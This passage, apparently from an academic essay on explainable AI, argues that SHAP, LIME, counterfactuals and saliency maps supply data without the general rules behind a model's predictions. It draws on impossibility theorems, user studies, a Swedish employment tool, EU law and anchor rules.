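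If a display prints the average alongside the contribution, as in "His back pain is 4, compared with an average of 5, and this raises the score by 0.1," a reader will almost certainly infer that milder pain is better. This is right for the falling model but wrong for the step model, where a patient with a back pain of 10 scores 0.6 and one with a back pain of 1 scores 0.325. Berman raises this objection to displays that combine attributions with average values, and adds that neural networks can react to very small changes in their input, so the suggested rule may fail even for patients whom a person would consider very similar.

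A counterfactual does show the surgeon that these two models differ. Suppose the hospital predicts "satisfied" when the score is 0.5 or above. The nearest change that flips our patient's prediction is to a back pain of 6 in the falling model and 3 in the step model. But consider a single-gap model, which gives a score of 0.6 at a back pain of 4, 0.4 at 6, and 0.5 everywhere else. It predicts dissatisfaction only for patients with a back pain of exactly 6.

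| Model | Score | SHAP contribution of a back pain of 4 | Nearest back pain that flips the prediction | Prediction at a back pain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 1 − pain/10 | +0.1 | 6 | Not satisfied |
| Step | 0.325 from 0 to 3, 0.6 from 4 | +0.1 | 3 | Satisfied |
| Single-gap | 0.6 at 4, 0.4 at 6, otherwise 0.5 | +0.1 | 6 | Satisfied |

The falling model and the single-gap model yield the same score for the patient, the same SHAP contribution, the same counterfactual and the same score for that counterfactual, but they differ on every patient with a back pain of 7 or more. A surgeon who sees both the SHAP contribution and the counterfactual therefore still can't tell whether severe pain counts against an operation.

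More counterfactuals can help distinguish models, but not always. If DiCE is allowed to change only back pain, it will find no second counterfactual for the single-gap model, and this failure would be a clue. However, a model that predicts dissatisfaction when back pain is 6, 8 or 10 but satisfaction when it is 7 or 9 shares three counterfactuals with the falling model, although the two disagree about patients at 7 or 9.

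Some programs turn a counterfactual into a phrase such as "back pain is too high", which is much closer to a rule. For a patient with a back pain of 6 in the single-gap model, the nearest values with the other prediction are 5 and 7, so "too high" and "too low" would be equally justified.

### One feature, two directions

All three models use back pain in the same way for every patient. A network that combines features may use it differently for different patients, so even the sign of its contribution may change.

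Suppose a model predicts satisfaction, with a score of 1, when a patient's pain either is mild or began less than a year ago, but not both. It gives all other patients a score of 0. As in the earlier example, the two features are independent and each is true of half the patients, so the average score is 0.5.

The first patient has mild pain that began years ago, so his score is 1. If we learn about the mild pain first, the expected score stays at 0.5, since half of the patients with mild pain have had it for less than a year. If we learn about it second, the expected score rises from 0.5 to 1. Mild pain's average contribution over the two orders is +0.25.

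The second patient has equally mild pain, but it began recently, so his score is 0. Learning about the mild pain first again changes nothing, and learning about it second lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. Mild pain now contributes −0.25, although the model, the background population and the severity of the pain are unchanged.

The rule is still false if it is qualified to say that mild pain generally supports satisfaction, because the model predicts satisfaction for half the patients with mild pain and half of those without it. The correct warrant is that mild pain supports satisfaction if the pain is long-standing. Neither patient's SHAP contributions include that condition, since they consist of one number for each feature.

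Researchers sometimes supply the missing generality themselves. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses Shapley values to explain tree-based models that predict complications in surgery. It correctly introduces the values as contributions to a single prediction, but then adds that a positive attribution means "the feature generally increases the output of the model". With "generally", the paper treats a datum about one prediction as a warrant. In the model above, mild pain has a positive attribution for one patient but does not generally increase the model's output.

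### Heatmaps

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image that colours the pixels that mattered most to a classification. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog with two such maps, one presenting the evidence that the picture contains a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it contains a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. They show which part of the picture the network relies on, but not what the network does with it.

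In Toulmin's terms, the highlighted region is the datum, and here the same datum is used to support two incompatible claims. Only a warrant could explain why the region favours "husky" over "flute". Rudin also objects to showing heatmaps only for the correct label. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, whichever class they are meant to explain. A viewer who sees only the map for "husky" will probably assume that the network recognised the dog's face, and might assume the same of a network that is always wrong.

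Suppose a heatmap of a patient's spine scan highlights one of the lower discs. The surgeon cannot tell from the heatmap whether the network responded to the disc's height, its brightness, a bulge towards the nerve or a mark left by the scanner. Similarly, as Berman notes, a feature attribution for a table of numbers does not convey which property of a value makes it count for or against the prediction, for example whether the model treats a back pain score of 4 as low or high.

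Heatmaps can still be useful. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), though otherwise critical of them, concedes that a map sometimes makes it clear that a network misclassified an object because it was looking at a completely different part of the image. A viewer can reach that conclusion without a warrant, because no sensible rule about huskies could rest on a patch of background. Confirming that a network is right for the right reason is much harder, because a map centred on the dog fits both sensible and senseless rules. Even the location shown may depend on the method. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and five colleagues, reports that researchers often get different results from different saliency methods on the same network.

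Rudin recommends renaming the output of such methods "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends", because it shows how predictions relate to features without being faithful to what the model computes. The suggestion is sensible, but even "trend" is too strong a word for a single SHAP contribution, as the falling and step models show.

### The impossibility theorems

I chose no realistic model above, a defender of SHAP might say, and trained networks may be better behaved.

 

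Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the difficulty affects every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. For a linear method, the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the patient.

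The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, such as functions made of many linear pieces. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Under these conditions, according to the 2022 preprint, a method "can provably fail to improve on random guessing for inferring model behaviour".

Suppose the surgeon must decide from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls as pain increases around our patient's value of 4. Her sensitivity is the probability that she answers "rises" when the score does rise, and her specificity is the probability that she answers "falls" when it does fall. If she guesses at random, ignoring the attribution and answering "rises" with probability p, her sensitivity is p and her specificity is 1 − p, which add up to 1. By the theorem, no way of using the attribution can guarantee a higher sum for every model in the class.

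The falling and step models, for example, both produce an attribution of +0.1. Whatever procedure the surgeon uses to interpret it, she must answer "rises" with the same probability p for both models, so she is right with probability p about the step model and 1 − p about the falling model. The attributions can match because a complete method compares the patient with an average, and almost any change to a flexible model near the patient can be offset by a change elsewhere. In the step model, the low scores for mild pain provide this offset.

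The theorem concerns what attributions can guarantee, so it does not imply that SHAP's numbers are random, or that a surgeon who relies on them will be right only half the time about the models hospitals actually use. If most of those models favour milder pain, she will usually be right to guess that a given model does. But she is then relying on her knowledge of typical models, and she can't tell from the attribution alone whether that model is an exception. The theorem applies to several practical tasks, including finding out how a model behaves near a case, detecting features it should not rely on, and advising people how to obtain a different decision. It does not cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not add up to the required difference, and in the paper's experiments LIME and simple gradients sometimes did better than chance.

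Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the worked example, the surgeon can do this easily by entering our patient eleven times, once for each back pain score from 0 to 10. The results distinguish all three models. They also provide a faithful rule about how the model treats back pain in patients who are otherwise like this one, which neither SHAP nor the counterfactual gave her. Berman's claim that no warrant can be generated for a black box is therefore too strong if it includes rules this narrow.

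If she wants a rule for all patients, the number of combinations she has to test grows quickly. Even ten features with eleven possible values each give about 26 billion combinations. And if a feature is continuous, the model may behave differently between two values she has tried.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) exploits the same weakness more deliberately. SHAP scores depend only on the model's expected output for each set of known features. The paper constructs a regression model that matches an earlier example on all of these expected outputs, so the two have identical SHAP scores. It argues that the scores are misleading in both cases.

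### What must be known about the model beforehand

If an attribution alone can't reveal the rule, it may still do so together with some knowledge of the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked how much knowledge this takes. They start from a class F of functions to which the model f is known to belong, and compare what remains possible before and after the explanation E of a case x₀:

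F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

F_predict is the set of all models that give this patient the same score, and F_explain is the subset that would also give him the same explanation. The explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model in F_predict, and informative if F_explain as a whole is less complex than F_predict.

They measure complexity by how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Take n cases, toss a coin to give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and look for the function in the class that matches the labels best:

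Rₙ(F) = E [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

This average is called the Rademacher complexity. Strictly, the formula uses a supremum, because a best function may not exist. A class that can fit any pattern of coin tosses has a high complexity, and knowing that a model belongs to it gives little idea of what the model will do next.

The definition exposes a weakness in faithfulness as a standard. Repeating that a score is 0.6 is a perfectly faithful explanation of the score, but it rules out nothing. Günther and colleagues also consider a straight line with tiny, steep ripples. Its slope at any one point depends on the ripple there, so a correct report of that slope is no help in finding the line's overall direction.

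Their results are largely negative for flexible models. Counterfactuals and gradients are uninformative if all we know is that the model is differentiable, meaning its output has a definite slope at every point. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general, but becomes informative if we know the trees are shallow. Counterfactuals become informative if we know the model is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its output can't change faster than some fixed rate.

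Suppose the developer guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per point of back pain. Of our three models, this limit rules out the step model, which jumps by 0.275 between 3 and 4. It also ensures that our patient, with a score of 0.6, would still score at least 0.5 with a back pain of 3 or 5. But the single-gap model also satisfies the limit, so the surgeon still doesn't know how the model scores patients with severe pain. To rule out the single-gap model, she would need a different guarantee, for instance that the score is monotonic in back pain.

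Günther and colleagues also distinguish between strong and weak counterfactuals. A strong counterfactual is the closest case with a different prediction, so every closer case must keep the original prediction. If the prediction for our patient first changes at a back pain of 6, the model must predict satisfaction at 3 and 5. This provides a small warrant with definite limits. In practice, the software only searches nearby until it finds some case with a different prediction. This is a weak counterfactual, and it does not guarantee that the cases in between keep the original prediction.

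They conclude that the problem lies more in trying to explain arbitrarily complex functions one case at a time than in any particular algorithm, and that nobody can deduce anything tangible from current explanations without further assurances. The first conclusion fits the worked examples well, but the second goes too far. The law-school counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues established that a network's predictions for certain black students depended on race, which is a tangible finding whatever else the network might do. One altered case can prove that a model depends on a feature, and this may be all that an investigator of discrimination needs. But a warrant has to state how the model treats that feature in general, which one case can't prove.

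### LIME's slope as a partial warrant

LIME fits this diagnosis less well than SHAP, because in raw-feature mode its slope shows that, around this patient, more pain goes with a lower score. This is general in the sense Hitchcock required, since it covers more than the case in dispute. The slope also distinguishes the falling model from the step model. If LIME compares back pain values of 3, 4 and 5 with equal weight, the slope is −0.1 per point for the falling model and about +0.14 for the step model.

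The difficulty is the scope of the rule. If we swap the falling model's scores for back pain of 3 and 5, the scores at 3, 4 and 5 become 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With a neighbourhood of one point on either side of our patient, LIME gives a slope of +0.1. With two points on either side, the slope is −0.06, and over the whole scale it is about −0.10. Whether the surgeon would conclude that more pain helps or harms depends on a width that the person running LIME chose and that is not part of the model.

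Ribeiro and colleagues proposed reporting how well the surrogate fits the black box, but a good fit within the chosen neighbourhood does not show how far the rule extends beyond it. In the narrow neighbourhood, the three scores lie exactly on a straight line, so the surrogate fits perfectly, even though the trend reverses just outside. With many features, it is also hard to state in words which patients belong to the neighbourhood, because LIME weights them by a distance that combines all the features.

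LIME's usual setting for tables compares back pain above 3 and up to 5 with all other values. This gives the rule a clearer boundary but no longer shows the direction of the effect. If every pain level counts equally, the coefficient is about 0.06 for the falling model and 0.12 for the step model, so its sign no longer distinguishes them. LIME also takes the boundaries from the training data, so the model may treat back pain of 3 and 4 alike even though a boundary separates them.

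LIME therefore supplies part of a warrant. To cite it faithfully, the surgeon must also state the neighbourhood and the quality of the fit, which few explanations in ordinary language do. She would have to say something like "in a linear approximation, over altered patients within this distance, more pain goes with a lower score".

### Replies in defence of attribution

In SHAP's defence, it was never meant to produce rules. Lundberg and Lee designed it to divide a score among features, and our patient's back pain does put him 0.1 above the average in both the falling and the step model. Günther and colleagues also acknowledge that SHAP recovers the components of a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, and that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model. A surgeon who knows that her model has the relevant form can safely infer more from the output. But someone who can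 guarantee a model's form can usually read the rule from the model itself, and so has less need of SHAP.

Another reply is that attribution methods score the wrong units. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the situation is even worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because scoring each feature separately can fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It then proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, and builds neural networks that attribute their own predictions this way. Grouping addresses part of the interaction problem. In the model that requires exactly one of mild pain and recent pain, the pair contributes +0.5 for the first patient, and this joint effect does not have to be divided between the two features. The group score is a better datum than separate scores, but "mild pain and recent onset together contribute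 +0.5" still does not state the rule that the model requires one without the other.

Some researchers accept that SHAP's scores can mislead and propose that domain experts check them, a response that *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* mentions. An experienced surgeon would notice if a model gave great weight to a patient's record number. But she can judge only whether an attribution makes medical sense, and it can be faithful to the model even if it doesn't.

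*Explainable AI needs formalization* gives a reason to expect such cases. It reports that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressor variables, features that have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model correct another feature. Suppose patients' reported pain reflects both their actual pain and a tendency to complain, and a second questionnaire measures the tendency alone. If only actual pain affects satisfaction, and the tendency is unrelated to actual pain, a good model will subtract the tendency from the reported pain. For a given level of reported pain, a stronger tendency to complain then raises the predicted satisfaction, although patients who complain a lot are no more satisfied than anyone else.

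A surgeon who sees this attribution might well dismiss it as nonsense, because the obvious warrant, that complaining patients are more satisfied, is false. Yet the attribution is faithful, and the model uses the questionnaire sensibly. She could just as easily approve of "his back pain is 4" under the step model, because she assumes the model is consistent with her view of mild pain. In both cases she is testing the output against a warrant she supplied herself.

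## What people infer when no warrant is given (2019–2026)

A missing warrant may do no harm, since a surgeon who supplies her own is doing what listeners do in every conversation. In an example Berman discusses, one person suggests walking along Walnut Street because it is shorter, and the other understands at once that shorter routes are generally better.

This works because listeners are selective about the rules they supply. According to Ellen Breitholtz, the rule must come to mind easily and fit what the listener already believes. Oswald Ducrot says that such rules also tend to be gradual, so listeners usually expect a monotonic relation. For example, the shorter a route is, the more strongly the rule favours it. Ducrot allows that a speaker can also rely on the reverse rule. Someone who wants exercise may object that Chestnut Street is "too short", although she too generally prefers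 short routes, and her companion can tell from her wording which rule she has in mind.

Berman's reply to the objection is that a model may not reason as its user does. Two people planning a walk have similar knowledge and aims, and either can ask a question when something seems wrong, but a neural network may have learned a relation that no person would think of. The rule that milder pain is better is gradual and medically familiar, so the surgeon will readily assume it, even for the step model, where it is false.

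Few experiments directly measure how often readers make this mistake. Most measure how well people feel they understand a system or how much they trust it, and some measure how well they can predict its outputs. A reader can score high on any one of these measures and low on the others.

### Feeling informed

In a psychology experiment, Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a bare request and 94% agreed when she added that she was in a rush. When she instead added "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason to let her go first, 93% agreed.

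*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on software. Thirty people with a background in information technology used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten received no explanations. Ten received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten read that the app used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake, and saw how certain the system was of each recommendation.

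Afterwards, two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results. Eight people given empty explanations agreed, as did six given real ones, although four of those six agreed strongly. Two people without explanations agreed with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", compared with nine given empty explanations and ten given real ones. The app recommended salad for lunch, which nobody without explanations chose, while four people in each of the other two groups did.

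With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues reported only descriptive results. The salad result also has a simpler explanation than the empty "because". Users read in the supposedly empty text that the recommended meal would give them the best result since the algorithm had calculated it, and three people who refused the salad mentioned this promise. The answers about understanding are better evidence that a sentence in the form of an argument can create a feeling of understanding without supplying any datum or warrant. Eight people felt they understood how the app worked, even though the researchers had scripted the recommendations and there was no working algorithm behind them.

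SHAP output contains information about a model, so it is a fairer test. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for an "illusion of explanatory depth", which is people's tendency to overrate how well they understand something complicated until they have to explain it. Psychologists first demonstrated this with objects such as bicycles and crossbows. Chromik and colleagues observed 40 people without technical expertise in moderated sessions, then repeated the study online with 107 crowd workers.

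The participants played private lenders on a loan platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. The table listed each applicant's values for seven features and shaded each cell by its SHAP value, the contribution of that feature to the prediction. Participants had to work out for themselves how the model treated applicants in general. They rated their understanding before and after being tested on it, and their ratings fell after the test.

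A fall in self-ratings shows that people had been overconfident by their own later standards, but they could still have learned a good deal from the SHAP table. An observation from the study that Berman singles out is more relevant here. Some participants assumed that features had monotonic effects, and called the model "illogical" when it violated this assumption. Ducrot would expect listeners to supply this kind of rule. Five of the seven features had only two possible values. For such a feature, the assumption can fail only if the same value raises the risk for one applicant and lowers it for another, as mild pain did in the model that required exactly one of two features.

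These participants noticed the conflict because they had 16 cases in front of them. A surgeon who sees one patient's explanation at a time is much less likely to notice it. Technical training does not seem to protect people reliably either. Chromik and colleagues cite earlier work by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took the visual output of explanation tools at face value and missed problems in the data and the models.

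### Diagnoses with a "because"

Doctors reading about their own specialty might do better, since they know which warrants are medically sound. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) turned the output of LIME and a counterfactual method into sentences and showed them to eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments. The physicians read ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. In each case the cause was an epileptic seizure, a syncope (an ordinary faint) or a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but has a psychological cause.

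For every case the physicians first gave their own diagnosis and reasons, then rated three generated explanations. One patient's explanations illustrate the types:

- The attribution sentence, built from LIME's output, was that the patient very likely had a syncope because the episodes occurred only while standing or walking and lying down could relieve the symptoms.
- The counterfactual explanation gave two conditions under which another diagnosis would have been most likely. For example, clear provoking factors and a strongly fluctuating course would have pointed to a psychogenic seizure.
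- The exclusion explanation gave reasons against the two other diagnoses, for instance that no psychiatric history was known.

In Toulmin's terms, the attribution sentence contains two pieces of data, a qualifier ("very likely"), and a claim. The exclusion explanation has the same parts, but its claim is about what the patient does not have. The counterfactual explanation gives altered data and the claims that would have followed, so the reader must work out the actual data. None of the three states a warrant or backing. The "because" in the attribution sentence implies that some rule connects fainting while upright with syncope, but the sentence does not state the rule or attribute one to the model.

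The physicians found the attribution sentences the most comprehensible and the most plausible, and rated all three types low to moderate for completeness. They mostly would not have used any of them to explain a case to a colleague, even though their own explanations looked much the same. One physician justified the syncope diagnosis by noting that the episodes happened only when the patient was standing or walking, and that sitting down could ease them. This is enough between two epilepsy specialists, since both know why posture matters in fainting.

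In interviews afterwards, the physicians said they were reluctant because they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the predictions were, and because they disliked getting the same types of sentence for easy and difficult cases. Several of their own explanations also called a case "typical" of its diagnosis. This word partly serves as a warrant, because it ties the patient to a general picture of the disease that a colleague can recognise and dispute.

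The ratings are even weaker evidence about faithfulness than they appear. If LIME's two most important features were not among those that medical experts had listed in advance as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less important features that were. The resulting sentences are more sensible, but they may not name the facts that most influenced the model. The replacement may also have helped the attribution sentences get the highest plausibility ratings, since the paper describes no such step for the other two types.

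The model was a Bayesian network, so it was also not really a black box. The researchers had specified the links between risk factors, diseases and symptoms by hand and estimated the probabilities from patient data. They could therefore have included something close to a warrant in the explanations, such as how much more common a symptom is in syncope than in epilepsy, but the templates had no place for it.

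The data were also open to dispute. One generated explanation ruled out epilepsy for the patient above partly because his episodes had no clear provoking factors, while one of the physicians listed provoking factors among the reasons for diagnosing syncope. A specialist can notice this disagreement because the explanation states the datum. It doesn't state the rule, so she can't notice a disagreement about the rule in the same way.

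An explanation that clashes with the reader's own rules can mislead in the other direction. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that were either meaningful or not very meaningful to a human. People who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they could observe its performance. They seem to have judged the model partly by whether its reasons resembled their own. People might also underestimate the accuracy of a model that makes sensible use of a suppressor variable, such as the questionnaire on patients' tendency to complain.

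### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can test whether readers know how a model will treat the next case by asking them to predict its outputs. Plausibility and trust don't show this. Warren, Keane and Byrne used this test in *Features of Explainability* (2022), with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, gender, duration of drinking, and whether the stomach was full or empty.

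Each participant judged 40 drinkers and learned the app's answer after each one. One group also received a counterfactual, such as that John, who was over the limit on 4 units, would have been under it on 3. A second group received a "because" sentence ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group received only the app's answer. All three groups then judged 40 new drinkers without feedback. The accuracy figures below cover both rounds.

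| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| "Because" sentence | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's output significantly more accurately than the control group. The "because" group's accuracy did not differ significantly from either group's, so the study did not show that people learned more from counterfactuals than from "because" sentences. The "because" group was, however, significantly less satisfied and less trusting than the counterfactual group.

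This was close to an ideal setting for the harmlessness objection. The formula is monotonic in the number of units, and everyone knows that more alcohol makes a driver more likely to be over the limit, so readers who supplied that rule were right. Yet the "because" sentence gave them little or no advantage over people with no explanation, presumably because they already knew the direction of the effect. They didn't know how much a person of a given weight can drink over a given time without exceeding the limit, and "because he drank 4 units" leaves that out. The counterfactual is more useful because it places the limit between 3 and 4 units, but it does so only for John.

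Participants also found numerical features harder than categorical ones. Between the first and second rounds, they improved on gender and stomach-fullness but not on units, weight or duration, whichever explanation they had received. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of different values matters more than whether a feature is numerical. If they are right, a back pain score with eleven possible values would be fairly hard, even if its effect were monotonic.

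People who can predict a model's output may still not use the model well. In 2020, Gajos and Glassman, with two co-authors, compared such prediction tasks with real decision-making in two online experiments and a think-aloud study. How well people predicted an AI system's output from its explanations did not indicate how well they made decisions with its help, and neither did their ratings of trust and preference. For example, a surgeon might learn to predict a model's output for almost every patient and still not notice when it is wrong.

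### What people explain to each other

When one person has to explain a model's prediction to another, the warrant sometimes becomes explicit. In *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems*, Berman and Howes (2026) had people chat in pairs about personality assessments a model had derived from one partner's taste in music. The other partner, the operator, saw the assessment and some information about its basis, and passed on what seemed relevant.

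Operators often named only a musical preference and, as speakers generally do, left the warrant unstated. But when one respondent asked why she came out as so disagreeable, the operator replied that "a person scores high in that category if they prefer non-live music", along with a major key and acoustic, non-instrumental pieces, and added that perhaps her preferences were different. The operator stated the warrant and left her to supply the datum, which she could easily do because she knew her own taste.

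Some respondents then asked about the backing. One learned that the assessments were based on about a thousand users of the music site Last.fm, called this "quite a small set", and pointed out that most people no longer use the site. Nobody could raise such an objection to a bare list of influential features, because the list contains no general statement that a sample could support.

Berman and Howes conclude that designers of explanatory dialogue systems have paid very little attention to explaining predictions through general rules or patterns, or to correcting false assumptions in a user's question. Their evidence is limited, since only 26% of the conversations touched on the topics they were studying, and they did not test whether respondents understood the model correctly. Operators mostly repeated the tool's information accurately but sometimes went beyond it, so a human intermediary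 does not guarantee faithfulness either. The conversations do show that people can state warrants in a few ordinary words when they have them. Berman later presented explanations of this kind to orthopaedic surgeons in a workshop, using a model simple enough to contain rules.

### Facts chosen to persuade

When an explanation consists only of data, it matters who picks the data and why. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) compared facts chosen by SHAP with facts chosen through a debate. It used hospital records of 18,585 patients treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each record described the patient's condition with 44 features, and a treatment was one of 25 dose combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

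In a debate, two software agents argue for rival treatments by taking turns revealing one feature of the patient at a time, until they have revealed six. A judge, which is a small neural network, then scores both treatments based on those six features. The researchers trained the judge on pairs of treatments, one that a clinician had given and one picked at random, assuming that a human judge would always prefer the clinician's.

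With six randomly chosen facts, the judge preferred the clinician's treatment 65% of the time. With the six facts that SHAP ranked highest, the figure rose to about 70%. The debating agents did better than SHAP in the same comparison, and in a related test their evidence brought the judge close to 90%. When an opponent trained to mislead the judge supplied half of the six facts, the judge still chose correctly about 85% of the time. With an agent that had learned to argue without an opponent, the judge's accuracy fell to 38%, which is worse than chance.

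No doctor took part, so the result does not show that debate would help a clinician. The comparison also favours the debaters, because they had practised on this judge, whereas SHAP picks out facts that influenced the treatment model, whether or not the judge responds to them. An agent can also argue for either treatment, so its evidence need not reflect how the treatment model made its choice. Still, in this experiment the facts that drove the model's output differed from those that best persuaded the judge. The result is also a reason to be wary of one-sided arguments, of the sort that might have persuaded Ye and Johnson's auditors. All six facts are data, and the judge had to get from them to a treatment using whatever it had learned in training.

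### A list of factors as an official reason

The Swedish Public Employment Service has used incomplete arguments in real jobseekers' cases. Its caseworkers had to use a tool that predicts who will soon find work and recommends what kind of support each person should get. They saw only the recommendation and ten factors that had influenced it, such as how long the person had been unemployed and which city they lived in.

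The written decisions follow the same pattern. According to Berman, they list "the following factors that contributed to the assessment", such as "your unemployment duration" and "your unemployment history". Jobseekers know roughly how long they have been out of work, so they can supply the datum for the first item themselves, but they cannot tell whether the model treated that time as long or short, or whether it raised or lowered the estimate. Someone who has moved to a smaller city and sees "city of residence" on the list may conclude that the move counted against him, when it may have helped him.

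The list does let the jobseeker point out factual errors, such as a wrong date for the start of his unemployment. But he cannot argue that a rule is unreasonable, or that it should not apply to someone in his position, because he does not know the rule.

The caseworkers were in no better position. One said in an interview that when the answer is no, one sometimes "cannot really understand what tilts the scale". Users of the nutrition app, by contrast, felt well informed by much less. Perhaps people who handle many cases, and have to face the applicants afterwards, are less likely to mistake a list for a reason. A few interview remarks are not enough to establish that, or to show how jobseekers read the letters.

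In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what such explanations must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court held that this includes an explanation, in a form the customer can understand, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

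"Principles actually applied" comes close to defining a faithful warrant. A principle is more general than the case at hand, and "actually applied" excludes a rule that merely sounds right. By this standard, a list of factors without the direction of each one's effect seems inadequate. The Court's example was more lenient. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Read narrowly, one counterfactual from DiCE would be sufficient, although it would not reveal the principle behind the decision. A more demanding reading would require the company to show how the result changes as her income or age varies, as the surgeon did when she entered the same patient eleven times with different pain scores.

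The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it may not apply to an agency whose caseworkers formally decide. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation even when a person makes the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If employment support counts as an essential public service under the Act, Article 86 could cover the Swedish tool.

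The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. "Main elements" is weaker than the Court's wording. An agency could argue that the ten factors are the main elements, while a jobseeker could reply that a factor explains nothing if nobody knows whether it counted for or against them.

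## Rules, value ranges and whole-model summaries (from 2018)

A jobseeker who knew the rule behind his assessment could at least dispute it. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to compute such rules from trained models, around a single case or for the whole model. Whether a computed rule can serve as a warrant depends on whether it is true of the model, how many cases it covers, and whether anything explains why it holds.

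### Anchors

LIME's users cannot tell how far an explanation applies beyond the case it explains. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates this with a network that predicts whether a review is positive. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. A user might then expect "not" to count towards a positive prediction in other reviews, but in "not good" it doesn't. The paper instead proposes if-then rules, called anchors. In this example, the anchor is that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the network almost always predicts that it is positive.

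Let x be the case, f the model and A a set of conditions that x meets. The software creates altered cases z from some distribution D, keeps those that also meet the conditions, and measures the rule's precision:

prec(A) = average over z from D(z | A) of [ 1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0 ]

Coverage, cov(A), is the share of all altered cases that meet the conditions. The software can only estimate precision from samples, so it looks for the rule that solves

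max cov(A), subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where τ is the required precision, set to 0.95, and δ is the accepted risk of error, set to 0.05. For tables of data, the software fixes the features named in the rule and draws the rest of each row from a real record.

The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time, such as "back pain above 3 and up to 5". It runs the model on samples to estimate each candidate's precision, and uses more samples for candidates that are hard to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates after each round, so it can recover from a poor early choice. In 2018, the search took between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation. Speed is still a concern, and *MAnchors* (2025) tries to shorten the search by reusing and transforming earlier rules.

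An anchor is a warrant, with the 95% acting as Toulmin's "generally". In one anchor, a model of re-arrest after prison predicts that unmarried black men with one to five prior offences will be re-arrested if their crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

They also tested whether anchors help people predict a model's output. The 26 participants were students with some training in machine learning. They first browsed ten predictions, then saw one explanation, then two. After each stage, they predicted the model's output for ten new cases. They could answer "I don't know" and were told to make a prediction only when very confident.

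| Model and explanation | Correct, of those answered | Questions answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| Income, one from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| Income, one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Income, two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| Income, two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest, none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| Re-arrest, one from LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
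| Re-arrest, one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest, two from LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Re-arrest, two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

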